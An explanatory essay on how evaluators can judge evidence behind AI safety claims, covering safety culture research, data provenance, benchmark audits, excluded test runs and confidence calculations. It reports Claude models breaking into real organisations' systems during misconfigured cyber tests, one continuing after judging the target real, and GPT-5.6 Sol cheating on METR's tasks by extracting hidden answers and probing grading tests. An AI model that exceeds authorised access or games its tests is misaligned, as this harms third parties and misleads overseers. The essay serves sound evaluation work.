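A record can show that a review took place, but not whether the reviewer felt free to object. ONR uses social research methods to find out. *Influencing improvements in safety culture using qualitative research methods* (Shaw, 2021), by one of ONR's principal inspectors, compares an organisation's culture to an iceberg. Rules, slogans and visible behaviour are above the water, stated values are just below the surface, and the assumptions that staff take for granted are much deeper. A company can rewrite its procedures without changing those assumptions.

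Inspectors combine interviews, focus groups, observation and documents so they can compare what managers wrote with what workers do on a night shift. They invite particular people instead of relying on volunteers, because those who wouldn't volunteer often hold the most valuable views. They may also group workers of the same grade, since people may speak more honestly when no superior is present. They continue until they hear nothing new, then sort what they have collected into themes.

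Shaw describes their work at a nuclear operator where staff had repeatedly broken safety rules. In 2018 workers told inspectors that managers put the schedule ahead of safety, and most of those who took part were actively disengaged from their jobs. The operator tried to improve, and the inspectors returned in late 2020. Workers' views of their managers' commitment to safety had improved in all six categories the inspectors examined, but their views of how fairly the company treated them had not notably improved. People still referred to workers and managers as "blue hats" and "white hats", after the colours of their helmets.

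Pandemic restrictions kept some focus groups small, and the inspectors worried that they had not heard quite enough. One of the operator's employees was on the assessment team, which made the findings more credible to managers but may have made some workers more cautious. Shaw also gives no figures for rule-breaking before and after the changes, so the case is better evidence that perceptions improved than that the site became safer.

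The method is still useful for questions that documents can't answer. In one of Shaw's examples, a company fails to get staff to report more incidents, and an inspector finds that employees believe safety isn't a priority. A reporting target may not help in that case. An evaluator who saw only the low number of reported incidents might have thought it was a good sign.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

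A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, belongs among the stated values in Shaw's iceberg. It sets out what a developer intends to do, but doesn't show that staff do it. A risk report, in which a developer describes the dangers of its models and its measures against them, is closer to practice, though the developer chooses what to include. A record of an internal review can reveal more if it names the people who objected and shows what changed because of them. Ten reviews without an objection could mean that the work was excellent or that the reviewers sign whatever they receive. The evaluator should ask to see a past review that delayed a launch or changed a result, and speak to the person who objected.

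Even careful staff may be wrong about the conditions of their own test. Anthropic learned this in July 2026, when it reviewed cybersecurity tests of its Claude models run in an environment operated by Irregular, an outside testing company. In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated system and find hidden data. Claude was told it had no internet access, but the machines were online. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that neither company knew about the misconfiguration until extra monitoring detected it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that it resulted from a misunderstanding between the two companies.

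Three models broke into the real systems of three organisations. One of them, Opus 4.7, attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) dates the earliest incident to April and Anthropic's discovery of all three to 24 July, so at least one break-in went unnoticed for twelve weeks or more. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, which means Anthropic's routine checks had failed to catch the problem.

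The review covered 141,006 runs, and Anthropic found break-ins in six of them, or about 0.004%. That figure leaves out any runs in which the environment was set up wrongly but no break-in was found. Such runs still matter to an evaluator, because the model is taking a different test from the one in the report. With internet access, a model could look up a solution and score higher, or waste its attempts on the wrong company and score lower.

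An engineer could have exposed the fault by trying to reach an outside address from every machine before each batch of runs and saving the results. The Eclipse Foundation's checklist includes a similar question about how sure staff are that their software builds don't access the internet. An evaluator of the scope test should ask for the results of such a check, because a statement in the report that the environment was isolated only repeats what the staff believed.

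Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had received false information. Anthropic was judging its own product, and the evidence for its view is mixed. One model stopped when it concluded that the system it had entered was real. Opus 4.7 continued after deciding that its target was probably real, although in two of its four runs it wrongly concluded that the target was a deliberate part of the exercise. The misconfiguration made the incidents possible but doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour.

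Anthropic's response resembles what ONR would expect after an independent team found faults. The company reviewed old runs and, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, extended its monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents. It also made requests of the outside organisations that test its unreleased models, and signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. The interviews may matter most, since transcripts can't show how two companies came to misunderstand each other about a network connection. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and METR needs Anthropic's consent to extend it.

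### Safety cases before training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training continues. This would partly answer Feakins and colleagues' complaint that developers write their safety cases after development has finished. It would also make safety cases depend more heavily on process evidence, because the trained model wouldn't exist yet and so couldn't be examined the way ONR's independent team examines a finished product.

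An independent team could still test what does exist, such as the network isolation, the monitoring, and the means of stopping the run. For example, it could stage a harmless breach and measure how long staff take to notice. Since a model may gain new abilities during training, the case would also need checkpoints where someone independent of the project's schedule reviews it and can halt the run.

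## How the data were collected, selected and labelled

Staff who follow a sound process can still base a result on poor data. Data curation is the work of collecting, selecting, labelling, excluding and storing data. In the scope test, any of these steps can change the violation rate without the report showing it. To check these steps, an evaluator needs the data's provenance, which is the record of where each item came from, who handled it and what they did to it.

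### Sourcing and sampling

For each task, the developer should record who wrote it, for which employer, when, and from what instructions. It should also keep the tasks that staff rejected. Suppose contractors delivered 1,400 tasks, and staff dropped 400 as unrealistic after trying them on an early version of the agent. If staff were quicker to call a task unrealistic when the agent overstepped on it, the remaining 1,000 are too easy. Readers can't tell this from a report that mentions only those 1,000. The evaluator should ask for the rejected tasks, with dates and reasons, and could run the agent on some of them.

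The tasks are also a sample of the work that customers will give the agent, so staff should record which tasks they sampled from and how they chose them. Suppose the agent oversteps on 0.1% of routine tasks and on 4% of tasks that involve a shared mailbox. If one in ten test tasks involves a shared mailbox, the overall rate in the test is 0.49%. If half of customers' tasks do, the rate in use will be about 2%, even though the agent behaves as it did in the test. The evaluator should therefore ask for violation rates by type of task, and for the developer's evidence about which tasks customers give the agent.

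A large number of tasks may also contain little variety. If the contractors invented 50 situations and wrote 20 versions of each, the results within a situation will tend to agree. Statisticians estimate how many unrelated tasks such a set is worth with the formula

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of tasks, m the number of versions of each situation, and ρ the correlation between results within a situation. With ρ at 0.5, the 1,000 tasks are worth about 95. A reader of the report can't discover this, but anyone who sees the contractors' templates can.

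### Labels

An evaluator cannot check the grading from the final labels alone. Staff should also keep each grader's first label, the version of the labelling rule the grader used, and every later change with the name of the person who made it.

Suppose graders first marked 11 transcripts as violations and a review cut the number to 4. The reviewers may have corrected seven false alarms. But if they looked only at flagged transcripts, they could only lower the count. The evaluator should ask how many labels changed in each direction, and how many unflagged transcripts got the same review.

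### Three audits of benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way to score them. Many benchmarks label a model's answer automatically, by comparing it with a stored solution or running software tests on it. In 2026, audits of three well-known benchmarks found far more faulty tasks than their users had reason to expect. All three measure capability, but the faults matter for safety because OpenAI uses capability results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. If a test rejects correct answers, the model looks less capable than it is, and perhaps less dangerous.

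OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 from an older benchmark. Each problem comes from a reported issue in open-source Python software, and the model must write a fix without seeing the tests that grade it. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

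The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of one particular solution. One test, for example, looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description, so a correct fix with a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

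The 59.4% error rate applies only to the 138 problems in OpenAI's sample, which OpenAI chose because o3 often failed them. If the other 362 problems are all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark is 16.4%. The sample would have included few problems whose tests accept wrong answers, because o3 would often have passed those.

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), identifies the company Scale AI as the benchmark's publisher. CAIS had adopted SWE-Bench Pro for its dashboard because it expected the benchmark to give a clearer signal of advanced coding ability.

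OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the public set). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinions before seeing the filter's analysis, and this review found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The 445 tasks that passed the filter did not get the same scrutiny, so both counts leave out any broken tasks among them.

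By then frontier models could pass 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least 75 or so broken tasks, or 10.3% of the total. Some of these probably had weak tests that accept incomplete fixes, the problem the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the tasks. Models may also have found the answers elsewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark. It had found that some models copied solutions from the software projects' records of past changes.

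The third benchmark, FrontierMath, consists of difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem. A second review of a random subsample found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised a thorough human review. Epoch then corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

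Epoch chose the problems for its 2024 check at random, which avoids the selection problem in OpenAI's first audit. But random selection can't correct for errors the reviewers overlook. The set has changed since 2024, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but if the problems were of similar quality, the second reviewers caught only about one faulty problem in eight.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that all scores rose on the corrected version, while the ranking of models stayed similar. The old scores were therefore roughly right for comparing models, but anyone who used them to judge how close a model was to a dangerous level would have underestimated the model's ability.

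OpenAI and Epoch each admitted faults in a benchmark they had put together, and such admissions deserve extra weight. OpenAI's verdict on Scale AI's benchmark is harder to interpret because OpenAI's models compete on it, though reaching that verdict also meant retracting OpenAI's own advice. In each case, the organisation that ran the audit also organised the reviews, so agreement among the reviewers is not an outside check. Anyone can examine the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks, but Epoch has published only twelve FrontierMath problems.

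### Contamination by training data

A model may do well on a test because its training data contained the questions or the answers. An agent trained on the scope test's tasks might stay within its scope on those tasks but overstep it on others. The developer should record when each task was written, who has had copies, and whether it has ever been online. Task writers can also put a canary string, a distinctive line of text, in every file so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. Usually only the developer can search the agent's training data for the tasks, so the evaluator should ask for the results of that search.

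OpenAI tested for contamination in SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-5 had 15 turns per problem to get each model to reproduce material it had memorised. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem's wording, for some tasks. Google's model could do so when given only the task's ID. Because GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them in its questions, OpenAI used another model to check for leaks, and people reviewed the strongest examples. The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores.

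A more direct check is to write new tasks and compare the results. Suppose the agent violates its scope in 4 of 940 runs on the old tasks and in 5 of 200 on new ones. If the true rates were equal, chance would put five or more of the nine violations among the new tasks only about 1% of the time. Either contamination or harder new tasks could explain the difference, so the same contractors should write both sets from the same instructions and withhold some of the tasks. For example, OpenAI paid for 300 FrontierMath questions and has access to their solutions, except for 50 that Epoch withheld at random for separate tests.

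### The 60 excluded runs

The agent made 1,000 runs in the scope test. Staff excluded 60 as faulty, and 4 of the remaining 940 showed a violation, a rate of 0.43%. If all 60 excluded runs were violations, the rate would be 64 in 1,000, or 6.4%. The 95% confidence interval, which covers only sampling error, is about 0.1% to 1.1%, so most of the possible error comes from the excluded runs. If the developer had promised a rate below 1%, six violations among the 60 would be enough to break the promise.

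Faulty runs may well contain more violations than other runs. An agent that deletes a system file or interferes with the logging software has committed a violation, and may also crash the test. Staff who remove every crashed run will remove those violations, even if they never look at what the agent did.

If staff fix the rule for excluding runs before the first run, they can't decide case by case after seeing how a run ended. The rule might be to exclude a run only if the environment fails to start or the transcript is incomplete. The evaluator can apply the rule to all 1,000 runs and see whether it excludes the same 60. The evaluator should also check for runs that staff should have excluded but didn't, because they may have kept faulty runs that happened to be clean.

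Even if the rule was followed perfectly, the excluded runs may contain violations. To check, the evaluator needs a log with each excluded run's number, the reason for excluding it, when the decision was made, who made it, and whether that person had seen the label. Suppose the log and transcripts show that 45 of the 60 excluded runs failed before the agent issued a command. Those runs can't contain a violation, so 955 runs remain. The other 15 crashed partway through, and each could contain a violation, so the rate is between 4 in 955 (0.42%) and 19 in 955 (2.0%). The evaluator can narrow that range by reading the 15 transcripts, but some doubt will remain if a crash erased the last few commands.

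If there is no log, the evaluator should read all 60 transcripts. Reading a random 20 would save little time. Even if none of the 20 contained a violation, the other 40 could still contain as many as six, at the 95% confidence level, which would put the overall rate at 1%.

Staff may prefer to repeat a faulty run instead of leaving a gap in the data. This is reasonable if they keep the results of every attempt. Otherwise, they can replace violations with clean results by trying again. If the agent oversteps on a task 20% of the time, and staff repeat the run once whenever it does and keep only the second result, violations will appear in only 4% of the final results.

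Runs can also be lost without anyone deciding to exclude them. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network of safety engineers, lists accidents and incidents in which data played a part. In a case added by SCSC (2021), importing Covid-19 test results into an Excel file cut off everything after 65,536 records. To catch such losses, staff should count the items at every handover. The evaluator can then compare the number of tasks, runs started, transcripts saved and labels given, and ask about any difference.

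### Cheating in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

Decisions about a few awkward runs can change a result far more than 0.43% to 6.4%. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it.

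METR calculated the time horizon in three ways, which differ only in how it scored the runs with cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Discarding the doubtful runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so it was not a neutral choice. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are meant to take 16 hours or more. With the remaining data, METR can barely distinguish a model that can do two days' work from one that can do several years' work.

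METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. This makes sense if the question is whether the model can solve the task as set. But when a developer argues that its model is not capable enough to be dangerous, the same rule gives the figure most favourable to the developer. METR had the rule before it tested this model. It also published the results under all three treatments of cheating, so readers can see how much the choice changes the figure. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would count as success under all three.

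METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the account before METR published it, because METR had received confidential information. METR said it understood the review to be about confidentiality and had not changed its conclusions because of it. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

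In a scope test, this kind of cheating may be what the evaluator is looking for. An agent that searches hidden files for the answer has probably left its authorised scope. If staff exclude such runs as invalid because the agent cheated, they will remove violations from the data.

### Versions and retention

The tasks, labelling rule, grading model, agent, test environment and analysis script can all change during a test. Staff should number each version and record which versions produced each result. The evaluator should ask for this record and a list of the changes. Without them, the evaluator could mistake the effect of loosening the labelling rule halfway through for an improvement in the agent.

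Two scores for the same model can be hard to compare, and an evaluator who knows only the scores may not be able to tell whether someone exaggerated. For example, the news site BusinessGhana reports that Epoch measured OpenAI's o3 model at around 10% on FrontierMath. This was well below OpenAI's highest claim but matched a lower figure that OpenAI had also published. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different version of the benchmark. One version had 180 problems and the other had 290.

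Even a correctly numbered version may be out of date. SCSC's *Data Safety Guidance* (2017) describes a Turkish Airlines aircraft that landed partly off the runway at Kathmandu in March 2015, ran onto soft ground and was damaged beyond repair. The aircraft's navigation database contained inaccurate, out-of-date coordinates. A set of tasks that reflected customers' work last year may no longer reflect it once the agent can use new tools.

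The developer should keep the raw transcripts, excluded runs, first labels and rejected tasks for as long as anyone relies on the result. With only a summary, nobody can make the kind of comparison that exposed Industrial Bio-Test, or recount the results when a customer reports a violation that the test should have caught. An evaluator can check retention by choosing ten run numbers and asking for the full transcripts while staff are on the call. This check does not show whether anyone has altered the files, but tamper-evident records can help to detect that.

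The Eclipse Foundation advises software projects to keep their own copies of everything they use, protected against deletion and changes to the history. It accepts that this is impossible for online services, where projects have to rely on the supplier's statements and their own experience of the supplier's people and processes. A grading model that runs on another company's servers is such a service. If that company retires the model, the developer can still show the old labels but can't repeat the grading.

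### Questionnaires, datasheets and pedigree scores

Evaluators can take some of these questions from SCSC's guidance, which treats data as a source of risk separate from hardware and software. SCSC (2025) includes a questionnaire on a supplier's data maturity, which a customer can use to choose a supplier or a company can use to audit itself. Its six groups of questions cover subjects such as organisation, training and process control. The questions include whether data assurance has a separate reporting line from software development, whether staff record how much of the data their tests cover, and whether they trace data errors back to causes in the process.

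Another questionnaire asks staff how far they agree with statements about their own work, for example that they would report a safety concern about the data and that they have enough time to deal with such problems. They can reply anonymously. A third scores the risk an organisation takes on with its data. On the question about complexity, simple data that staff can easily verify and trace to the source gets 1 point, while data that nobody can verify or trace gets 10. Each answer has a space for reasons, which will often be more informative to an evaluator than the score.

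SCSC also adapts the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which a team applies a list of guidewords to each part of a system and considers what could go wrong. For data, the guidewords include "partial loss", "multiple" and "loss of sequence". In the scope test, "partial loss" could mean that a transcript lacks the command that broke the rules. "Multiple" could mean that staff counted a clean run twice. "Loss of sequence" could mean that a user's permission appears in the log before an action that actually came first, so a grader would pass the transcript. SCSC's guidance is voluntary, and SCSC warned in the 2017 edition that following it was not an accepted way to comply with any standard.

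A datasheet documents a single dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018, by analogy with the sheets that come with electronic components. The people who made the dataset answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled the data, what they removed, whether they kept the raw data, what uses it is suitable for and who will maintain it. A datasheet for the scope test would give the contractors' instructions, the reasons for the 60 exclusions and the known gaps in the tasks. It is more useful to the evaluator than a supplier questionnaire, because a company with excellent general procedures may not have followed them for this test.

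Pedigree scoring is for data whose error nobody has measured. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz introduced it in 1990 as part of NUSAP (numeral, unit, spread, assessment, pedigree), a notation for uncertain figures in science that informs public policy. For the scope test, the numeral is 0.43, the unit is per cent of runs, and the spread is 0.1 to 1.1. The assessment is a judgement of how reliable the figure is, and the pedigree describes how people arrived at it. Assessors usually score pedigree from 0 (weak) to 4 (strong) on several criteria, with a written description of what each score means.

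The scores below are one plausible assessment of the scope test. Under "basis", a direct measurement from a large sample gets 4 and speculation gets 0. Under "method", 4 means the best available practice. Under "validation", 4 means someone has compared the data with independent measurements.

| Input to the result | Basis | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 940 runs contain 4 violations | 4 | 3 | 2 |
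| The 60 excluded runs contain none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The tasks resemble customers' work | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Assessors can compare each input's pedigree with its influence on the result. The assumption about the excluded runs scores very badly and could move the rate from 0.4% to 6.4%, so it deserves attention before a third opinion on the 940 labels. As with ratings of competence and independence, it is safer to keep the scores separate. They also can't replace an error estimate, because a 2 doesn't mean half the error of a 1 and another assessor might reasonably give different numbers.

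A completed datasheet doesn't show that its answers are true, and the data can be bad even if they are. For example, Epoch could have written truthfully that expert mathematicians had reviewed every FrontierMath problem, and OpenAI that three experts had independently reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified. An evaluator who receives a datasheet for the scope test should pick a few runs at random, including some of the excluded ones, and trace each from the contractor's draft of the task to the final count.

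## Judging the source when there are no data about it

An evaluator can trace a run from the contractor's draft to the final count only if the developer kept the records and will show them. Sometimes there is almost nothing to trace, because the team is new or the company won't say who graded the transcripts. The evaluator still has to decide, and what they can reasonably conclude depends on why the data are missing.

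### Why the data are missing

Suppose the developer has a log of the 60 excluded runs but refuses to show it. The refusal is evidence, and its strength depends on how often a developer with nothing to hide would also refuse. Suppose 30% of developers with a clean log would withhold it, perhaps to protect customers' information, and 90% of those with an embarrassing log would. If the evaluator first thought there was a 50% chance that the log was clean, the refusal lowers that chance to 25%. If a contract forbids every developer to show such logs, a refusal is not evidence either way. The evaluator should not give the developer credit in either case for what the log might contain. Without the log, the violation rate could be as high as 6.4%, and a cautious evaluator would use that figure.

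Data may also be missing because nobody has collected them. For example, the developer may never have measured how often its grading model misses a violation, though an engineer could do so in a few days. The evaluator can then reach a provisional conclusion and say which result would overturn it. The gap counts slightly against the developer if the measurement would have been easy, because a company that wanted to know the result would probably have measured it.

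*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes how British regulators handled such a gap when they licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The reactor's main protection system relied on software and was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant's safety case then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because there was support for a stronger reliability claim about the simpler hardware system beside it. The regulators accepted that the software system met this weaker requirement, based on how it was produced and an analysis of its code.

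Engineers tested the software extensively under realistic conditions only after the reactor had its licence. The tests supported the figure of one in 1,000 with high confidence. About 4,600 demands without a failure are enough for 99% confidence in that figure, if the tests resemble real use and the testers recognise every failure. The regulators had therefore relied on the developers' methods to support a claim that engineers could measure directly. The regulators turned out to be right, but Bishop and colleagues point out that it was never clear how confident the assessors had been in either figure.

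In other cases no relevant data can exist yet. A developer can't have results from a model it hasn't trained, and a company that has never made an agent has no record of claims about agents. Some claims are too demanding for any feasible test. Aviation has a controversial requirement that certain flight-critical systems have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in any hour, and a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

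When no data about a source can exist, their absence counts neither for nor against it, so it is a mistake to treat having no record as having a good one. The evaluator can start from how similar developers have done, adjust for what is known about these people and their methods, and state the result as a range. The evaluator should also check whether the data really are impossible to get, because the members of a new team have usually worked somewhere before, and a developer with no record on agents can still ask its graders to label transcripts with known answers.

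### Evidential reasoning

An assessor who knows nothing about a team might rate its competence in the middle of a scale, but a team known to be mediocre would get the same rating. Nair and colleagues use evidential reasoning, a technique that lets an assessor record the difference.

The assessor rates each factor on a scale of five grades. For a checklist question, these run from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("absolutely"). The assessor's belief in a grade is a number between 0 and 1, and the beliefs for one question may add up to less than 1. The remainder is unassigned belief, which represents ignorance, so someone who knows nothing about the team assigns no belief to any grade. Each question also has a weight for its importance relative to the other questions under the same heading, and these weights add up to 1.

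The worked example uses the railway checklist for hazard logs, which has two questions about independence and two about competence. The assessor answers 4 ("yes") with a confidence of 0.8 when asked whether someone other than the log's developer verified the log. The assessor answers 5 with a confidence of 1.0 when asked whether the record names the manager the team reports to. These two questions each have a weight of 0.5.

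To combine the answers, the method first multiplies each belief by its question's weight. The first answer puts 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 on grade 4 and leaves 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 unassigned. The method holds back the other 0.5 because this question has half the weight. The second answer puts 0.5 on grade 5, and the method holds back the other 0.5. The method then multiplies every part of the first answer by every part of the second.

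| First answer | Second answer: grade 5 (0.5) | Second answer: held back (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 (0.4) | 0.20, in conflict | 0.20 to grade 4 |
| Unassigned (0.1) | 0.05 to grade 5 | 0.05 unassigned |
| Held back (0.5) | 0.25 to grade 5 | 0.25 held back |

The method discards the cell marked as a conflict, because the two answers contradict each other there. It also removes the 0.25 held back on both questions. This leaves 0.20 for grade 4, 0.30 for grade 5 and 0.05 unassigned, a total of 0.55. Dividing each by 0.55 gives the result for independence: 0.364 on grade 4, 0.545 on grade 5 and 0.091 unassigned.

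For competence, the assessor answers 3 ("maybe") with a confidence of 0.5 to the question about attendance records, and 4 with a confidence of 0.8 to the question about information on the team's competence. The same steps give 0.231 on grade 3, 0.462 on grade 4 and 0.308 unassigned. Combining independence and competence, again with equal weights, gives the overall trustworthiness of the log:

- 0.099 on grade 3, "medium";
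- 0.452 on grade 4, "high";
- 0.281 on grade 5, "very high";
- 0.168 unassigned.

Nair and colleagues' summary of this result doesn't fit the numbers. They say that the median of the distribution is 0.099 and conclude that confidence in the log is "Medium". But 0.099 is only the belief in the middle grade. The assigned beliefs total 0.832, so the median is the grade where the running total, counted from the lowest grade, passes 0.416. That grade is "high". Nair and colleagues also treat 0.099 as the assessor's confidence in the assessment itself and rate that confidence "Very Low". By their own earlier definition, it is the sum of the assigned beliefs, 0.832, which would be "Very High" on their scale.

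In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a review for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reproduced the calculation in a spreadsheet and got the same beliefs. They noticed that the summary rule would give "Medium" whatever the assessor answered. The error affects only the labels, but an evaluator who received the labels without the distribution could not have spotted it.

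The choice of weights also affects the result. If competence is weighted 0.6 and independence 0.4, as in Nair and colleagues' illustration of the personnel factor, the belief in "very high" falls from 0.28 to 0.20 and the unassigned belief rises from 0.17 to 0.20. The change is modest, but nobody has data for choosing between the two sets of weights.

If the assessor gives the same answers about independence but knows nothing about the team's competence, the method assigns 0.24 of the belief to "high" and 0.36 to "very high", and leaves 0.39 unassigned. It helps that the method shows so much of the belief as unassigned, but more than 60% of the total still supports a high rating for people who may not be able to do the job.

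### How doubt about the source limits a claim

A rating such as "high" is hard to use in a calculation of risk. Engineers who need a number sometimes reason informally that if they are nearly certain a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, they can safely claim a failure rate of one in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues worked out when this reasoning is justified.

Suppose an expert claims that the probability of failure is no more than y, and has a doubt x that the claim is true. The expert will say nothing more about what they believe. The most pessimistic reading is that the failure probability is exactly y if the claim is true, and that the system fails every time if the claim is false. The overall probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

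y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

If the claimed figure y is 0.001 and the doubt x is 0.05, the bound is 0.051, about fifty times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt. Making the claim ten times stronger, with y at 0.0001, lowers the bound only to 0.050. Halving the doubt instead lowers it to 0.026. When the doubt is about the people behind the evidence, learning more about them can therefore lower the bound far more than a better test result would.

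Under this bound, an expert would need 99.91% confidence that the true failure probability is no worse than one in 10,000 to use a figure of one in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues accept that this is too conservative to be practical when the expert has only prior beliefs.

An evaluator can relax it by asking what would happen if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a more general formula:

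R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

Here P is the probability that the safety argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₂ is the risk if it isn't. Bishop and colleagues' bound is the case in which R₂ is 1, meaning that the agent oversteps on every task. That is unlikely even if the scope test was worthless. If the evaluator has good reason to think the agent would overstep on at most one task in ten, the result for the same claim and doubt is 0.006 instead of 0.051. The reason has to come from somewhere other than the doubtful source, such as permissions that the customer controls.

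The bound also falls quickly once the system has worked without failure. The table gives some of Bishop and colleagues' results for an expert who claims a failure probability of at most 0.0005.

| Demands without a failure | Bound if the expert is 95% confident | Bound if the expert is 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0505 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.0133 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.0023 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.00088 | 0.00057 |
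| 1,000 | 0.00052 | 0.00050 |

A single success makes a large difference because it rules out a system that always fails. More successes can't bring the bound below the original claim of 0.0005 unless the expert also thinks the system may have no faults. An expert who is 99% confident in the claim and thinks there is a one-half probability that the system has no faults could use a bound of 0.00019 after 1,000 successes. Bishop and colleagues think an expert might reasonably believe that a very simple system may have no faults if its designers had formally verified parts of it, but it is hard to see how anyone could believe this of an agent built on a language model.

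These figures assume that the demands resemble real use and that nobody overlooks a failure. If the expert doubts the developer, the runs also have to come from someone else, because more favourable results from the developer may add nothing.

### Doubting one person at a time

An evaluator who can't measure someone's competence can use a simple sensitivity analysis to find out whether it matters, by assuming different values for it and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

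Suppose the result of the scope test is sound only if the tasks, labels and exclusions are all sound. The evaluator gives the tasks a 0.95 probability of being sound. Two graders label every transcript separately, and the labels are sound unless both graders do their job badly. A competent grader does the job badly 5% of the time, and an incompetent one 50% of the time. One analyst decides which runs to exclude, and makes the right decisions 98% of the time if competent and 50% if not. The evaluator first gives each of the three people a 0.9 probability of being competent. The table shows what happens when that probability falls to 0.5.

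| Whose competence the evaluator doubts | Probability that the result is sound |
|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0.88 |
| One grader's | 0.86 |
| The analyst's | 0.70 |
| Both graders', if they make the same mistakes | 0.64 |

If the evaluator needs a probability of at least 0.8, there is no point in investigating a single grader, but the analyst is worth investigating because nobody else checks the analyst's exclusions. The input figures are guesses, so the evaluator should vary them too.

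The last row of the table describes a weakness that is easy to miss in a safety case. Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree, with each piece of evidence on its own branch, so a reader may not notice that the same person trained both graders. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, who wrote *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (2025), became interested in the problem when, after a safety case had been issued, a piece of test equipment turned out to have been out of calibration. The discovery cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment, throughout the tree.

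In one study, researchers labelled each piece of evidence with details such as who produced it, who approved it, when, and with what equipment. They tried this on a safety case for an imaginary train-control system, with 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence. A program searched for suspicious patterns, such as an approval that came too soon after the document was ready. When it found one, it lowered the confidence assigned to everything else the same person had approved and recalculated confidence in the top claim.

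In one example, Jane Green approved a 29-page verification report 2 hours and 52 minutes after she could first have seen it. The program flagged this as too fast. She had approved almost all the other verification reports, so doubting her approvals reduced confidence in the top claim by 67.68%. Few readers of the original tree would have guessed that the case depended so heavily on her.

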